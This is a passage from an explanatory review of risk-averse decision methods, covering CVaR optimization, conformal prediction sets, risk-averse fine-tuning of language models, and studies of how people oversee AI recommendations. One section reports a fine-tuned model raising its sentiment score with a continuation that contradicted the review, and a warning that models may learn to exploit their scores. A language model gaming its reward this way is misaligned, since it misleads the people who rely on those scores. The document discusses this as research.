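Some of these differences may be noise. Qiu and colleagues promise standard deviations over repeated runs, but their tables contain none. CatBoost, a standard prediction program they also tested, has the same forecast errors as Utility-Only and also picks the highest predicted utility, but its average utility (0.811) and tail loss (0.327) differ from Utility-Only's. The difference in average utility is as large as the drop from Utility-Only to CVaR-Risk. The difference in tail loss is 0.042, well below the 0.106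 by which CVaR-Risk improves on Utility-Only, so the reduction in tail loss is the more credible result.

Because Utility-Only maximizes a predicted median, the comparison leaves open whether expected utility with a concave curve would have reduced losses just as well.

### The headline gains

Qiu and colleagues report that the full system improves risk-adjusted utility by 7.95% and cuts tail loss by 23.78% compared with Deep Ensembles, which averages several neural networks and doesn't optimize tail risk. Compared with CVaR-Risk, which does optimize tail risk, the gains are 4.35% and 17.11%. The full system also has slightly higher average utility than CVaR-Risk, so on these figures the parts other than tail-risk optimization improved both the average and the tail.

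Risk-adjusted utility favors TRUST-ESD by design. It is the average utility minus a penalty weight times the average risk score, and TRUST-ESD's own score also subtracts risk. A method that ignores risk when choosing will naturally do worse on this measure.

The arithmetic also has a problem. The formula has a single penalty weight, but if its risk term is the "risk exposure" in the table, the weight would have to be 0.46 for Utility-Only and 0.02 for the full system. Using the tail loss instead doesn't produce a single weight either. Qiu and colleagues may have meant another risk score that they don't report, perhaps one that each method calculates for itself, but then the results would be hard to compare.

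If every method had a weight of 0.46, the full system would still come first, but its lead over Deep Ensembles would shrink from 7.95% to about 2.5%. CVaR-Risk would score slightly below Deep Ensembles. CVaR-Risk needs a weight above about 0.27 to beat Utility-Only, so the ranking depends on how risk-averse the user is.

The reliability figures are also incomplete. The full system's intervals contain the true utility in 93.9% of cases, compared with 92.8% for Deep Ensembles. Wider intervals would produce the same improvement, but Qiu and colleagues give no results for average width, although they list it as a measure. They don't state the target coverage either.

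### Removing one part at a time

In an ablation study, researchers remove one part of a system and measure what changes.

| Part removed | Average utility | Tail loss | Risk-adjusted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.218 | 0.815 |
| CVaR | 0.826 | 0.338 | 0.741 |
| Conformal calibration | 0.812 | 0.259 | 0.768 |
| Policy rules | 0.822 | 0.249 | 0.776 |
| Risk memory | 0.814 | 0.241 | 0.793 |
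| Explanations | 0.820 | 0.232 | 0.786 |

CVaR appears to matter most, since removing it raises the tail loss by 55%, but the ablation may exaggerate its contribution. The system without CVaR still has calibrated intervals, a penalty on width, the memory and the policy rules, yet its tail loss of 0.338 is worse than the 0.302 of the much simpler Uncertainty-Penalized method. Either the extra parts do harm when CVaR is absent, or the versions with and without CVaR differ in some other way, such as their weights.

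Removing the explanations raises tail loss from 0.218 to 0.232, which is even harder to understand. The system explains a score after calculating it, so removing the explanation shouldn't change which strategy it recommends. If this increase is random variation, much of the risk memory's effect, a change from 0.218 to 0.241, could be random too.

### The case study

Qiu and colleagues also show how the system scored two strategies in one case. The penalties and total for Risk-control can be calculated from the percentage changes they report.

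| | Aggressive | Risk-control |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.812 | 0.742 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 0.156 | 0.052 |
| Risk penalty | 0.241 | 0.071 |
| Compliance | 0.781 | 0.971 |
| Final score | 0.524 | 0.698 |

TRUST-ESD recommends Risk-control, although Aggressive has the higher utility. This illustrates the intended behavior but doesn't show that the recommendation was better, because Qiu and colleagues don't compare what the two orders earned. They also don't give the order quantities. If predicted demand was 100, Risk-control would have ordered 15 units fewer than Aggressive with an interval of 90 to 110, but 25 more with an interval of 60 to 150.

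These totals are also difficult to reproduce. If the two penalties already include their weights, the formula gives both final scores only when compliance has a slightly negative weight, so following company policy would lower a strategy's score. The penalties may instead be unweighted, in which case nobody can check the totals without the weights.

### What the test says about oversight

The last stage of TRUST-ESD is a manager's review. Qiu and colleagues define two measures for it, how often a recommendation goes to a manager and how often the manager overrides it, but they give no results for either in the text or tables. They report no human participants and list "real-world human feedback settings" as future work. A recommendation goes to review "if required", but they set no threshold for when review is required.

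It is also unclear what the memory contained about overrides during the test. No managers took part, so there were no real overrides to store, and Qiu and colleagues don't mention simulating any.

The paper reports a governance compliance rate of 96.7% for TRUST-ESD, compared with 88.1% for Deep Ensembles. This rate is the share of recommendations that comply with the policies. TRUST-ESD checks for compliance before recommending anything and Deep Ensembles doesn't, so we would expect TRUST-ESD to have a higher rate. The paper doesn't list the policies, so a reader can't judge whether complying with them would protect a business.

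Explanation fidelity, which rises from 0.752 to 0.834, measures how closely an explanation matches the system's calculation. An explanation can be faithful even when the score it explains is bad, and only experiments with people can show whether managers would notice that the score is bad.

The audit record would help a later investigation because it stores the situation, the available strategies, the scores and the manager's response. But as defined, it leaves out the VaR, which an auditor would need, and the eventual result, which the memory needs to learn from a decision.

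### No replication so far

As of October 2026, the paper appears to have no later version, public code or independent replication. Another team couldn't repeat the test exactly without the costs, the weights, the tail share and the selection of products.

The closest work supports some of the same ideas but doesn't test this system. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) apply conformal calibration to inventory decisions, using data from an online grocer. One of their methods chooses the order with the best worst-case result over a conformal set. The other takes a target, such as a maximum cost, and chooses the order that misses it by the least for a given size of forecast error. They report better reliability and lower operating costs. They also advise prioritizing accurate forecasts, and warn that scaling intervals by a second model's estimate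 of the error can backfire when that estimate is noisy.

*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) presents a method that protects against a wrong forecast by preparing for the worst distribution close to the predicted one. In an inventory test, the method reduced regret (the shortfall from the best possible decision) by 60% in rare situations compared with trusting the forecast. Both studies suggest that allowing for forecast errors can improve stocking decisions, but neither compares CVaR with expected utility.

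## Tests in sequential decisions and language models

Direct comparisons between CVaR and the plain average are more common in reinforcement learning and language-model training, with mixed results. In a simulated trading task, training for CVaR reduced losses but also greatly reduced average profit. In a simulated spacecraft landing, it appeared to make both the average and the tail worse. Training language models on their worst outputs usually improved those outputs, but a tutoring system performed worse when it chose among finished answers by their worst case than when it did not choose among them.

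### How CVaR changes what an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes a series of actions, gets a reward after each one, and learns by trial and error to maximize the total reward, or return. Standard methods learn the average return from each action. Distributional methods learn the whole distribution of returns, for example as 50 quantiles, so the agent can also calculate a CVaR.

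After each action, a distributional agent updates its predictions in three steps:

1. It picks the best next action in the situation it has reached.
2. It takes the predicted returns of that next action, discounts them slightly because they come later, and adds the reward it has just received.
3. It moves its predictions for the original action toward the result.

In step 1, an average-maximizing agent picks the action with the highest average return. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) changes that criterion. Its agent keeps track of the reward collected so far and uses its current estimate of the β-quantile of the return from the start as a target. It picks the action with the smallest average shortfall below the target, and re-estimates the target from time to time. This is the precommitted form of CVaR, so the agent doesn't abandon its plan halfway.

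Suppose the target is 60 and the agent has collected 50. An action that pays a sure 10 and one that pays a sure 500 both leave no shortfall, so the agent has no reason to prefer the 500. The target rises only if the agent happens to take the better action often enough to raise its estimate of the β-quantile. Moghimi and Ku call this problem "Blindness to Success", a name from earlier work.

Methods that learn directly from complete attempts have a similar problem. To estimate how a change in behavior would affect CVaR, they use only the worst β share of attempts. With 100 attempts and β at 0.05, the agent learns from only five. All five are failures, so the agent can learn from them what to avoid but not what works.

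Yu and Shen (2023), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, change the rewards instead. Their agent chooses a threshold for the next reward as if it were an extra action. The new reward is

(1 − λ) × reward − (λ/β) × shortfall below the threshold + discounted λ × next threshold

where λ is the weight on CVaR. Any standard learning method can then maximize the average of these new rewards. The method applies CVaR to each reward separately, so a good month can't make up for a bad one. Yu and Shen report less variable results at β = 0.05, but only on two toy problems with ten and seven states.

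### Trading and landing

In Moghimi and Ku's trading task, the price fluctuates around a long-run level. The agent has ten chances to buy or sell, and pays a penalty for any stock it still holds at the end. In the landing task, the agent steers a spacecraft down through random wind and loses 100 points if it crashes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across training runs, with five runs per method in the landing task. QR-DQN is a standard distributional method. The other four rows use Moghimi and Ku's model with different objectives.

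| Training objective | Trading, average | Trading, CVaR at β = 0.2 | Landing, average | Landing, CVaR at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (QR-DQN) | 1.40 ± 0.09 | −1.76 ± 0.27 | 32.7 ± 9.0 | −24.8 ± 23.4 |
| Average | 1.43 ± 0.03 | −1.36 ± 0.09 | 27.4 ± 12.9 | −8.1 ± 17.4 |
| CVaR, β = 0.5 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | −0.44 ± 0.05 | 23.3 ± 12.6 | −12.3 ± 11.7 |
| CVaR, β = 0.2 | 0.56 ± 0.08 | −0.21 ± 0.04 | 22.3 ± 12.7 | −13.5 ± 14.5 |
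| Half average, half CVaR at β = 0.2 | 1.11 ± 0.08 | −0.68 ± 0.19 | 31.7 ± 11.2 | −2.9 ± 20.6 |

In the trading task, changing the objective from the average to CVaR at β = 0.2 cut the average loss in the worst fifth of cases from 1.36 to 0.21, and cut the average profit by 61%. But an agent that never traded would get exactly 0 every time, so its CVaR would be 0, which is better than the CVaR-trained agent achieved. Moghimi and Ku prove that their method keeps raising a lower bound on the objective, but not that it finds the best policy.

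In the landing task, the agents trained for CVaR had a lower average and a worse tail than the same model trained for the average. The policy with the best CVaR is by definition at least as good in the tail as any other, so the worse tail must come from training that failed to find that policy, not from the objective itself. Moghimi and Ku point to blindness to success as a particularly significant cause, along with approximation errors and the randomness of the task. The result is weak evidence that caution does harm, because the differences are only about 5 points and their standard error, with five runs each, is about 8 to 10 points.

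In the landing task, the apparent benefit of training for CVaR depends on the baseline. Training for CVaR at β = 0.2 seems to improve the tail from QR-DQN's −24.8 to −13.5, but training Moghimi and Ku's own model for the plain average improves it more.

In trading, the mixed objective halved the tail loss and kept 78% of the average profit. In landing, it had the best tail result in the table and nearly the best average, although these differences are again within the noise.

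Moghimi and Ku also show how to calculate the tail share that a precommitted agent effectively uses later on. In one trading run that started at β = 0.5, the share fell to 0.17 after the first trade, then fell to 0.08, rose to 0.82 and ended at 0. A person reviewing the agent's trades could use this figure to see how cautious each one was meant to be.

### Adjusting caution after each loss

Conformal decision theory controls losses without predicting a distribution. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, start with a dial λ that makes a system bolder as it turns up. After each decision, the system observes its loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates the dial:

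new λ = old λ + γ × (limit − loss)

This is the update from adaptive conformal inference, except that it uses the size of the loss instead of a count of misses. As before, γ is the step size.

The guarantee requires a safe setting, at or below which the average loss over some number of steps K stays within the limit whatever happens. If the dial starts a distance D above that setting, the average loss after t steps is at most

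limit + (D/γ + K) / t

With D = 0.5, γ = 0.1 and K = 1, the average loss can exceed the limit by at most 0.06 after 100 steps and 0.006 after 1,000. The rule controls this average but not the tail, and Lekeufack and colleagues give no guarantee about utility.

One test simulated a robot picking items from a conveyor belt, with a limit of 5% on failed grasps. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, the method did as well as a rule given the right speed in advance. Meeting the limit reduces successful grasps by roughly 40%, according to the simulation's formulas. The robot would succeed about 8 times per step at full speed, with 20% of grasps failing, and about 4.75 times per step at the speed that meets the limit.

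A second test simulated five years of hourly stock trading 100 times, with a limit of 25% a year on the sum of all losing trades. A greedy strategy bought whenever the predicted return was positive and bet on a fall otherwise. With a useful predictor, the greedy strategy had the highest return but broke the limit, while the conformal method had the second-highest return and stayed within the limit. With a misleading predictor, the conformal method still stayed within the limit but didn't have the best return.

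The third test used a single video of pedestrians, with a simulated robot that had to cross the scene while keeping an average distance of at least two meters from the nearest person. A planner that ignored people took 8.6 seconds and hit someone. One that gave avoidance a fixed, high weight never reached its goal. The conformal method took 16 to 20 seconds, compared with 25 to 27 for a method that steered the robot around calibrated prediction sets. The conformal method was safe at three of four step sizes. At the smallest, it hit someone even though its average distance was 3.3 meters, so meeting a limit on average loss does not guarantee that the robot avoids collisions.

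*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) applies the approach to several agents that each control themselves. It has the same bound on average loss, which does not guarantee a limit on tail losses. Chen and colleagues' online method addresses this by controlling CVaR while conditions change.

### Training language models on their worst answers

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers with a high average reward. A penalty limits how far the chatbot drifts from its original behavior.

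In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) changed the last stage of training so that the model learns only from the lowest-scoring answers in each batch. To counter blindness to success, they started with a model that had already learned from good examples. They used whole batches at first, then gradually reduced the share of answers used to β.

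They tested this on film reviews, which the model had to continue in a positive tone, and on comments, which it had to continue without toxic language. With the small model GPT-2 and three training runs, the average score on the most negative film prompts rose from −1.16 under ordinary RLHF to −0.44. On the worst prompts in two sets of comments, the average rose from 1.69 to 2.06 in one set and from 2.56 to 2.83 in the other. In a single run with the larger GPT-J, the score on film reviews also rose, from −1.51 to −1.11. The tail in these tests consists of difficult prompts, so the scores don't measure how bad the worst of many answers to an ordinary prompt would be.

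Chaudhary and colleagues also report better results than RLHF across all prompts, which is surprising because RLHF optimizes for average reward. Either the ordinary RLHF model hadn't finished learning, or the penalty kept it closer to its starting point. Another of their tests fits the second explanation. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76, but it also made the model worse at predicting a sample of well-written text, which suggests the model had moved further from its starting point.

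Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained separate models at several tail shares with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The table compares the most cautious model with the one closest to an average-maximizer, over five runs with a very small model. CVaR at β = 0.8 leaves out only the best fifth of answers, so it is the figure closest to an average.

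| Task | β in training | CVaR at β = 0.2 | CVaR at β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| | 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 0.9 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| | 0.1 | −0.105 | −0.086 |

Caution improved the tail results in all three tasks. It lowered the near-average result only for film reviews, by 0.10, which is well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.25).

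Liu and colleagues' main contribution is a single model that takes β as an input, so the user can change β without retraining. Their method keeps the answers outside the tail and gives each the same reward, a learned estimate of the β-quantile. On harmful answers, the single model had a CVaR of 8.54 at β = 0.2, compared with 8.58 for a model trained at that level. Stating the risk level in the prompt of an untrained model gave a CVaR of only 0.98.

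### Choosing among finished answers

A system can also leave the language model unchanged, generate many answers and pick one. Daheim and Gurevych tried this for replies to math students and for reviews of research papers. In tutoring, the system doesn't know which teaching strategy, such as asking a question or giving away the solution, suits the student. A small model assigns a probability to each strategy, and a larger one rates each of 32 replies under each strategy. The expected-utility rule uses the probabilities of all the strategies, while the max–min rule uses a conformal set of strategies with α = 0.05.

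A separate reward model scored the replies chosen by expected utility at 0.892 on average, random replies at 0.858, and those chosen by max–min at 0.809. Max–min did poorly because the sets were too wide, containing 77% of all strategies on average. More than half of the sets included giving generic replies and telling the student the solution. These strategies had the lowest ratings, so max–min picked the replies that suited them best.

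The results for reviews, averaged over three runs, were less one-sided. Expected utility beat random choice with all three language models tested, and max–min usually did too. With Qwen3, max–min had the highest scores on three of four criteria for one set of papers, but for the other set it produced less actionable reviews than random choice did. In a further test with Mistral, generating more candidates, up to 192, improved expected utility's results but worsened max–min's. All these figures are averages, so they don't show whether max–min prevented the worst replies or reviews.

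### When the utility is a learned score

In the trading and landing tasks, the simulator determines the rewards, and the distribution comes from random prices and wind. In the language-model tests, the distribution comes from different prompts, randomness in the model's output, or uncertainty about the right teaching strategy. Another model scores the utility of each answer, so the "worst" answers are the ones it scores lowest.

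Errors in the score matter more when a system learns mainly from the tail. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and a classifier catches 80% of them but also flags 4% of harmless answers. It then flags 0.8% of all answers correctly and about 4% wrongly. With β at 0.05, only about a sixth of the tail is harmful, so most of the training would be on answers that need no correction. The harmful answers that the classifier misses may never enter the tail.

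A score can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. One prompt in Chaudhary and colleagues' test was a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, and broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued, "was fantastic and I loved." The sentiment score rose from −2.99 to 0.69, even though the continuation contradicted the rest of the review.

Liu and colleagues warn that models may learn to exploit the score, and they recommend human evaluation. As a partial check, they had a different language model judge how safe the answers were, and their method again did about as well as models trained for each tail share. That check didn't include the model trained at β = 0.9, so it doesn't confirm the advantage of caution over near-average training.

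### When the gain disappears

Downside rules improved the tail most clearly when bad outcomes were common enough to learn from and the system could do something about them. The gain disappeared when training failed to produce the cautious policy, as in the landing task, or when the prediction sets were too wide to separate good answers from bad ones, as in tutoring. It would also disappear if the score were unreliable for the answers in the tail.

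The gain from CVaR can also shrink when the average-maximizing system improves. In the trading task, switching from QR-DQN to Moghimi and Ku's model cut the tail loss by 23%, although both aimed for the highest average. Cases in which CVaR seems not to lower the average, such as the film reviews in Chaudhary and colleagues' test, need particular care, because a properly trained average-maximizer should have the highest average. Part of CVaR's apparent benefit may come from correcting poor training.

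Only Daheim and Gurevych's test applied expected utility to explicit ratings of how good each outcome would be. The other tests compared cautious rules with averaging raw rewards, profits or successes, and none tried a concave utility function. Researchers could add one to most of these methods by transforming the total reward before averaging.

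## What people do with prediction sets and risk scores

In the tests described so far, a simulator or a second model evaluated the results, and nobody reviewed the recommendations. Three experiments published in 2023 and 2024, with nearly 4,000 participants in total, tested how well people label images or text using prediction sets. The sets often made people more accurate than fixed lists did, but people also missed correct answers they were shown. Participants were not asked to choose among strategies or shown a CVaR.

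### What better oversight means

Suppose a manager reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Recommendation is wrong | Recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Manager overrides it | 60 | 90 |
| Manager accepts it | 40 | 810 |

She catches 60% of the errors. If each of those 60 overrides leads to the right choice, she and the system together are right 870 times, compared with 900 for the system alone. Her review therefore lowers accuracy, but it could still be worth having. If a wrong recommendation costs the firm 2,000 and a needless override costs 50, her overrides save 120,000 and cost 4,500.

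Better oversight would mean more correct overrides, fewer wrong ones, more errors caught before they do harm, and less time spent. At two minutes per review, the manager spends about 33 minutes for each error she catches. Her override rate, one of the measures proposed for TRUST-ESD, doesn't measure how well she is doing. It is 15%, and would still be 15% if all 150 overrides were wrong. Trust is also separate from the quality of oversight, because a person can trust a system and still miss its mistakes.

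An experimenter has to choose a selection rule before counting how many overrides were correct. Hullman, Wu and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object to judging decisions by their outcomes, because a sensible choice can turn out badly and some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a manager replaces strategy A, which pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −200 otherwise, with strategy C, which pays 45 for certain. The override leaves her 55 worse off with probability 0.9 and 245 better off otherwise. It is a mistake by average payoff but correct by CVaR with a tail share of 0.1. Labeling tasks avoid this problem because each item has one right answer.

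### Conformal sets against fixed-size sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial with 450 people recruited online. Each person did one of three tasks and got either no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set, with 50 people in each combination. The two kinds of set had nearly the same coverage, so the trial tested whether a set that grows when the model is unsure helps people more than a set of fixed size.

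The table gives effect sizes for accuracy. An effect size of 0.5 means the group averages differ by half the typical spread between participants.

| Task | Average labels in conformal set | Three labels vs no help | Conformal set vs no help | Conformal set vs three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 1.68 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Identifying emotions in comments | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
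| Classifying names in sentences | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference of 0.3. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label. Cresswell and colleagues tested the effect of set size by giving another 50 people larger conformal sets in the emotions task. Their accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% for people given the original sets and 55.4% for those given the fixed lists.

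The sets didn't consistently save time. People with conformal sets were significantly faster than people without help only when classifying names.

For emotions and names, the model's top choice was more accurate than people with conformal sets. In the emotions task, the model alone was right 67.2% of the time. The conformal sets contained the right label for 91.8% of the test comments, so people must have mislabeled about a third of the comments even though the right label was in the set. For objects, people working with the model were more accurate overall than the model alone, but the model's weakness on some objects, such as batteries and buckets, tended to make people less accurate than they were on their own.

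Participants could choose labels outside the set. In the emotions task they chose from the conformal set 92% of the time, which matched the stated coverage. They may have known how far to rely on the sets, but the match doesn't show that they left the set in the right cases. If they had left it at random, only about one departure in twelve would have been from a set that lacked the right label. Measuring oversight would require counting those departures separately.

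### Unfamiliar images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels. The researchers recruited 600 people and analyzed data from 599. Each person labeled 16 images with no advice, one suggested label, ten suggested labels or a conformal set. The one-label and ten-label displays also showed the model's confidence in each label. Twelve of the 16 images had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made them unlike the images used to calibrate the model.

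On ordinary images that the model found hard, people with conformal sets averaging 8 labels were right about 74% of the time, compared with 65% for ten labels and 56% for one, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. When the sets averaged about 51 labels, accuracy with them fell to about 53%. The results for the altered images were:

| Altered images | No advice | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set |
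|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, about 30 labels in the set | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, about 91 labels in the set | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The middle row measures oversight directly. The single suggested label was wrong for all ten images in that group, so anyone who saw it and answered correctly had overridden it. People who saw the label answered correctly 17% of the time, compared with 24% for people without advice. The ranges overlap slightly, but the difference suggests that wrong advice led some people away from an answer they would have found alone.

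In the last row, the ten suggestions included the right label for only two of the ten images. People who saw them were right 30% of the time, compared with 52% for people without advice. The conformal sets contained the right label for nine of the ten images, yet people who used them did no better than those without advice.

The conformal guarantee didn't apply to the altered images, because they were no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. The sets kept their coverage in this test by growing very large. Zhang and colleagues don't show how well people would do if coverage also failed.

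Of the people shown conformal sets, 48% chose all their answers for altered images from the sets, compared with 25% of those shown ten labels and 3% of those shown one. This is not clear evidence of over-reliance, because the sets nearly always contained the right label and people choosing from 91 labels still have to use their judgment. Over-reliance is easier to see with the one-label and ten-label displays, where people did worse than they would have without advice.

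The amount people would pay for the advice was only weakly related to how much it helped them. At the end, they said what they would pay to have the same display in another round. The averages were $1.70 for one label, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for conformal sets. The displays had raised their earnings by about $0.86, $0.88 and $0.98 respectively.

The two studies' results differ partly because they compared conformal sets with different alternatives. Cresswell and colleagues compared short conformal sets with three unranked labels shown without confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues compared conformal sets that could run to dozens of labels with lists that showed the model's confidence. Together, the studies support short sets from an accurate model, but not conformal sets in general.

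### Making people choose from the set

If people often pick a wrong answer outside a good prediction set, a system could require them to choose from the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this on 2,751 people, who chose among 16 labels. Those who had to choose from the set performed better than those who could pick any label.

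The system also learns how large the sets should be. It assumes that someone who picks the right label from a larger set would also have picked it from a smaller set that still contains it. Each answer then provides information about several coverage levels, so the system needs far fewer trials to find a good one.

De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, explain the result of that experiment by comparing two kinds of case. Among people who could choose freely, cases where the set contained the right answer but the person gave a wrong one were more common than cases where the set lacked the right answer but the person found it. Some of the wrong answers may have come from within the set, and restricting people to the set wouldn't have prevented those. But the comparison still suggests that letting people override the set did more harm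 than good in this task.

Restricting people to the AI's suggestions prevents correct overrides as well as wrong ones, which becomes dangerous when conditions change. In the last row of Zhang and colleagues' results, people forced to choose from the ten suggestions could have been right at most 20% of the time, while people left alone were right 52% of the time.

De Toni and colleagues also show that conformal sets aren't always the best sets to restrict people to. In an example that uses their numbers with disease names added, a patient has melanoma with probability 0.4, psoriasis with probability 0.35 and ringworm with probability 0.25. If the patient has melanoma, the doctor picks each of the three equally often. If the patient has psoriasis or ringworm, she picks the right disease 60% of the time and melanoma 40% of the time, but never confuses psoriasis with ringworm. Choosing from all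 three, she is right 49% of the time. If the system removes melanoma from the list, she always recognizes the other two, so she is right 60% of the time.

A conformal set usually includes labels in order of probability, so it would never leave out the most likely label and keep the others. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the most accurate set is computationally hard in general. Their proposed method adds labels one at a time, based on which labels the expert has confused in the past, and did better than conformal prediction in simulations.

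Optimizing accuracy alone is also dangerous in this example, because the most accurate list guarantees that the doctor misses every melanoma. Anyone who cares about the worst outcomes would reject that list, and so would an expected-utility maximizer who gave a missed melanoma a low enough utility.

### Studies closer to medical practice

The participants in Cresswell's and Zhang's experiments were members of the public, but a doctor or a manager might use the same sets differently. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) describes a study of 32 throat specialists and trainees in China. Each clinician assessed 25 patients from voice recordings and other information, choosing one of seven diagnostic categories. One to two weeks later, they saw the same cases with their first answer and an AI assessment card, and could keep or change each answer.

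The study counts changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which comes much closer to measuring oversight than overall accuracy does. But because the unaided round always comes first, some changes could come from a second look at the case rather than from the card. A comparison group that reassessed the cases without the card would separate the two effects. The study also measures how well AI advice corrects clinicians. Measuring how well clinicians correct the AI would require looking only at cases where the card is wrong, and the study treats its analysis by model correctness as exploratory.

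Other medical papers examine the sets without testing how clinicians use them. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the labels several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes too. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) calls a study with practicing radiologists "crucial for clinical adoption" and leaves it to future work.

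### Why coverage may not be what a decision maker needs

Hullman and colleagues argue that a coverage guarantee doesn't determine how someone should act. Given only calibrated probabilities, a person who maximizes expected utility has one correct procedure, which is to act as if the probabilities were true. There is no such procedure for a prediction set, because it gives no probabilities for the labels inside it.

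Suppose a doctor knows from experience that conditions X, Y and Z have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An AI system gives her the set "Y or Z" with 95% coverage. She could use it in several ways:

- If she keeps her own odds within the set and treats the coverage as applying to this patient, Y gets a probability of about 63%, Z about 32% and X 5%.
- If she ignores her own odds and treats the labels in the set as equally likely, Y and Z each get 50%.
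- If she follows the max–min rule, she needs no probabilities and picks the treatment whose worst result over Y and Z is best.
- If she has seen many earlier sets and their outcomes, she can use how often Z was the truth when the set was "Y or Z".

If a treatment for Z is worthwhile only when Z is at least 40% likely, the first doctor would withhold it and the second would give it. Only the last method gives a correct probability based on the set, and it doesn't use the coverage guarantee directly. The first method is wrong because 95% is an average over patients, and sets of this kind might contain the truth much less often.

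Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants formed their own view first and then checked whether it was in the prediction set, while others read the set first and looked for the best match.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) shows how much a person's way of choosing from a prediction set can matter by simulating two extreme users. One always recognizes the right label if it is in the set, and the other picks from the set at random. With 90% coverage and five labels in every set, the first would be right 90% of the time and the second 18%. Raising coverage helps the first user even if the sets grow, while for the second, smaller sets may be worth some loss of coverage.

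A second problem is that the person may have information that the model lacks. Companies and hospitals often keep people in charge because they expect them to have such information. Suppose a manager has heard that a supplier is close to bankruptcy, but the AI system's data don't include this. Prediction sets could achieve their stated coverage on average and still be badly wrong about this supplier. Calibrated probabilities have the same weakness. Hullman and colleagues conclude that designers should find out what the expert knows before deciding what the system should show.

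Prediction sets are useful in a narrow range of situations, when people know something the model doesn't but can't consider every possibility. Someone who knew exactly how the evidence relates to the outcome would learn nothing from a set, and someone who knew nothing beyond the model's data would usually do better by following the model.

### How defenders of sets can reply

Hullman and colleagues concede that people may not use probabilities correctly either, so a correct procedure doesn't guarantee better decisions. The trial by Cresswell and colleagues supports prediction sets on this point, because people became more accurate even without a prescribed procedure. But the trial didn't compare sets with calibrated probabilities, so it can't show which people use better.

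Prediction sets can also reduce the number of options a person has to consider. A doctor with a few minutes per patient can't consider a thousand conditions, and a short list shows her where to look. This argument is weaker for longer sets and has little force for a set of 91 labels.

A third reply is that designers can build prediction sets around the decision. Kiyani and colleagues' theorem gives a person who maximizes VaR a definite procedure, the max–min rule. Hullman and colleagues accept this as a reasonable approach in some medical settings, but it doesn't help someone with a different attitude to risk. They suggest that designers could instead require a minimum utility and maximize coverage subject to that requirement.

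*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a different method, which designs sets and actions to limit severe errors and tests whether the data are sufficient to support a claimed limit. Across three medical imaging settings, the method certified an overall limit of 5% for COVID-19 images and for a collection of skin images, but it couldn't certify a limit of 1% in any of them. A lower limit is harder to certify because it requires more severe cases. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5%, a hospital needs 59 severe cases without an error. For 1% it needs 299, and more if it tests several claims at once.

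The size of the calibration set matters for ordinary coverage too. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that, because the usual guarantee holds at any size, inexperienced clinicians may rely on calibration sets that are too small. The paper still describes the method as valuable with enough data.

### Checking a decision that a person proposes

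The systems described so far offer advice before the person decides. CREDO, which Zhou, Orfanoudaki and Zhu (2025) propose in *Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment*, starts with the person's own decision and calculates an upper limit on the probability that another decision would have been better.

Suppose a retailer can order in three sizes and a manager proposes the middle one, which is best if demand turns out to be between 80 and 120. CREDO works as follows:

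1. A model simulates a possible demand, say 105. This is 15 away from the nearer end of the range, so the middle order remains best as long as the simulation is off by no more than 15.
2. The system checks past errors. If 12 of 19 calibration cases had errors of at most 15, this simulation gets a score of 12/20, or 60%. (The extra case in the denominator is the new one, as in other conformal methods.)
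3. The system repeats this for other simulated demands. A demand of 98 is 18 from the nearer end and might score 14/20, or 70%. A demand of 130 is outside the range and scores zero.
4. It averages the scores and subtracts the result from 1. Here the average is about 43%, so the manager sees a risk of at most 57%.

The guarantee needs exchangeable data, and it holds only on average over cases and calibration sets. The limit shown for a particular order can be too low.

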